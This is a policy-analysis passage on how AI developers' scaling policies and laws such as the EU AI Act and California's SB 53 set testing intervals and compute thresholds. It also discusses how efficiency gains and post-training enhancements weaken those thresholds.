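Early company policies expressed the interval between tests in effective compute. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required new tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, set the interval at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase, or every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

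Anthropic's informal rate of 3× a year shows how such a margin would work. Three months of post-training improvement would multiply effective compute by 3^(1/4), or about 1.32. If effective compute also grew fourfold from other sources before the next test, the total increase would be about 5.3×. The developer would then have to act when a model was still a factor of 5.3 below the dangerous level. At 10× a year, the factor would be 7.1.

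Openly released models need much larger margins because the developer cannot withdraw them as post-training methods improve. Over five years, a gain of 3× a year compounds to 243×, and a gain of 10× a year compounds to 100,000×. If the 10× gain happens only once, the margin for the same five years is only 10×. That range is too wide for developers to plan around, so it matters in practice whether a published gain will recur. These margins also hold only if dangerous abilities follow the same scale as the benchmarks used to estimate the rate.

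Anthropic has since made the pace of progress a trigger. According to Cotra, the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold that is met when Anthropic observes or expects capability gains at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

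Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

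Using pace as the trigger removes the need to put each enhancement on a compute scale, because an index of test scores is enough for the speed condition. But to apply the condition about causes, someone still has to divide the progress among AI labour, research compute, larger training runs and one-off discoveries such as reasoning training. Tadepalli and nostalgebraist dispute that division.

### Training-compute thresholds in law

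Most legal thresholds count actual operations without adjusting for efficiency. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The count covers work that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

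These rules count compute that a developer moves from pretraining to post-training, but they miss the gain from an enhancement that uses hardly any compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the EU's threshold after fine-tuning that adds 1 percent, even if the fine-tuning has a CEG of 10 and brings the effective compute to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Prompts, scaffolds and longer answers add nothing to the compute total.

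The EU has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company takes on a provider's obligations if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning with 1 percent of the original compute would use 10^23 FLOP, about a thirty-third of the threshold. If 85 percent of the compute for Cursor's Composer 2.5 came after Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor used more than five times as much as the original run, far above the threshold. The test measures how much compute a company used, which is a poor guide to how much more capable the model became.

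*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four potential loopholes: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using more inference compute than is optimal. Each can preserve or raise capability while reducing the training compute that counts toward a threshold.

Efficiency gains make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time, even if no developer tries to evade it. At Ho's central guess of 10× a year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a year. The same drop would take seven months at the fast end of his interval and more than three years at the slow end. A legislature could lower the threshold on a schedule, but the schedule would depend on a rate that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

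One response is to set a low limit on training compute and a separate one on post-training. MIRI's technical governance team has proposed that countries agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to do so safely. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, and would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10^22 FLOP.

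The post-training limit would stop a developer from adding a huge amount of reinforcement learning to a permitted model, but not from using techniques that need little compute. Fine-tuning with 1 percent of the compute of a 10^24 FLOP training run uses 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the limit. Even the extended reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think, which added about 8 percent to the project's GPU-hours, would probably have fallen just below the limit. The proposal therefore still relies on the low ceiling for the base model to limit what these techniques can achieve.

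Ruiloba Portilla defends relying on training compute even though models can also improve by using more inference compute. Ord had worried that long reasoning could give a model trained with 10^24 FLOP the performance of one trained with 10^27. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and extra tokens eventually stopped helping. Making up for each tenfold reduction in training compute also takes 10 to 100 times more inference compute, so making up for a thousandfold reduction would take 1,000 to 1,000,000 times more on every task. An organisation might pay for that on a few important problems, but is unlikely to for a product with millions of users. Ruiloba Portilla adds that the useful token budget has grown over time on most of the benchmarks, so the limit on gains from extra tokens may offer less protection in future.

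The reply is weaker when each model's long reasoning becomes training data for the next, because the developer then generates that reasoning once instead of on every use. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this loop are in place. Running models is getting much cheaper, and developers already favour small models trained on a lot of data, with sizes shrinking by about 42 percent a year relative to the compute-optimal size. Public data don't show whether companies are running the loop at scale. The EU's counting method would at least include the compute used to generate synthetic data in the total.

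Another reply is to use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. The EU's threshold creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below it for other reasons, such as its capabilities. Eth and Davidson consider compute thresholds a valuable start, but expect rapid software progress to make them outdated for the leading developers. They recommend continuous monitoring of companies' research and tests of the strongest systems in internal use. Tadepalli instead favours limits on the compute that companies use for research. Such a limit would cover the experiments that produce new enhancements, including those that use too little compute to show up in the training compute of any one model.
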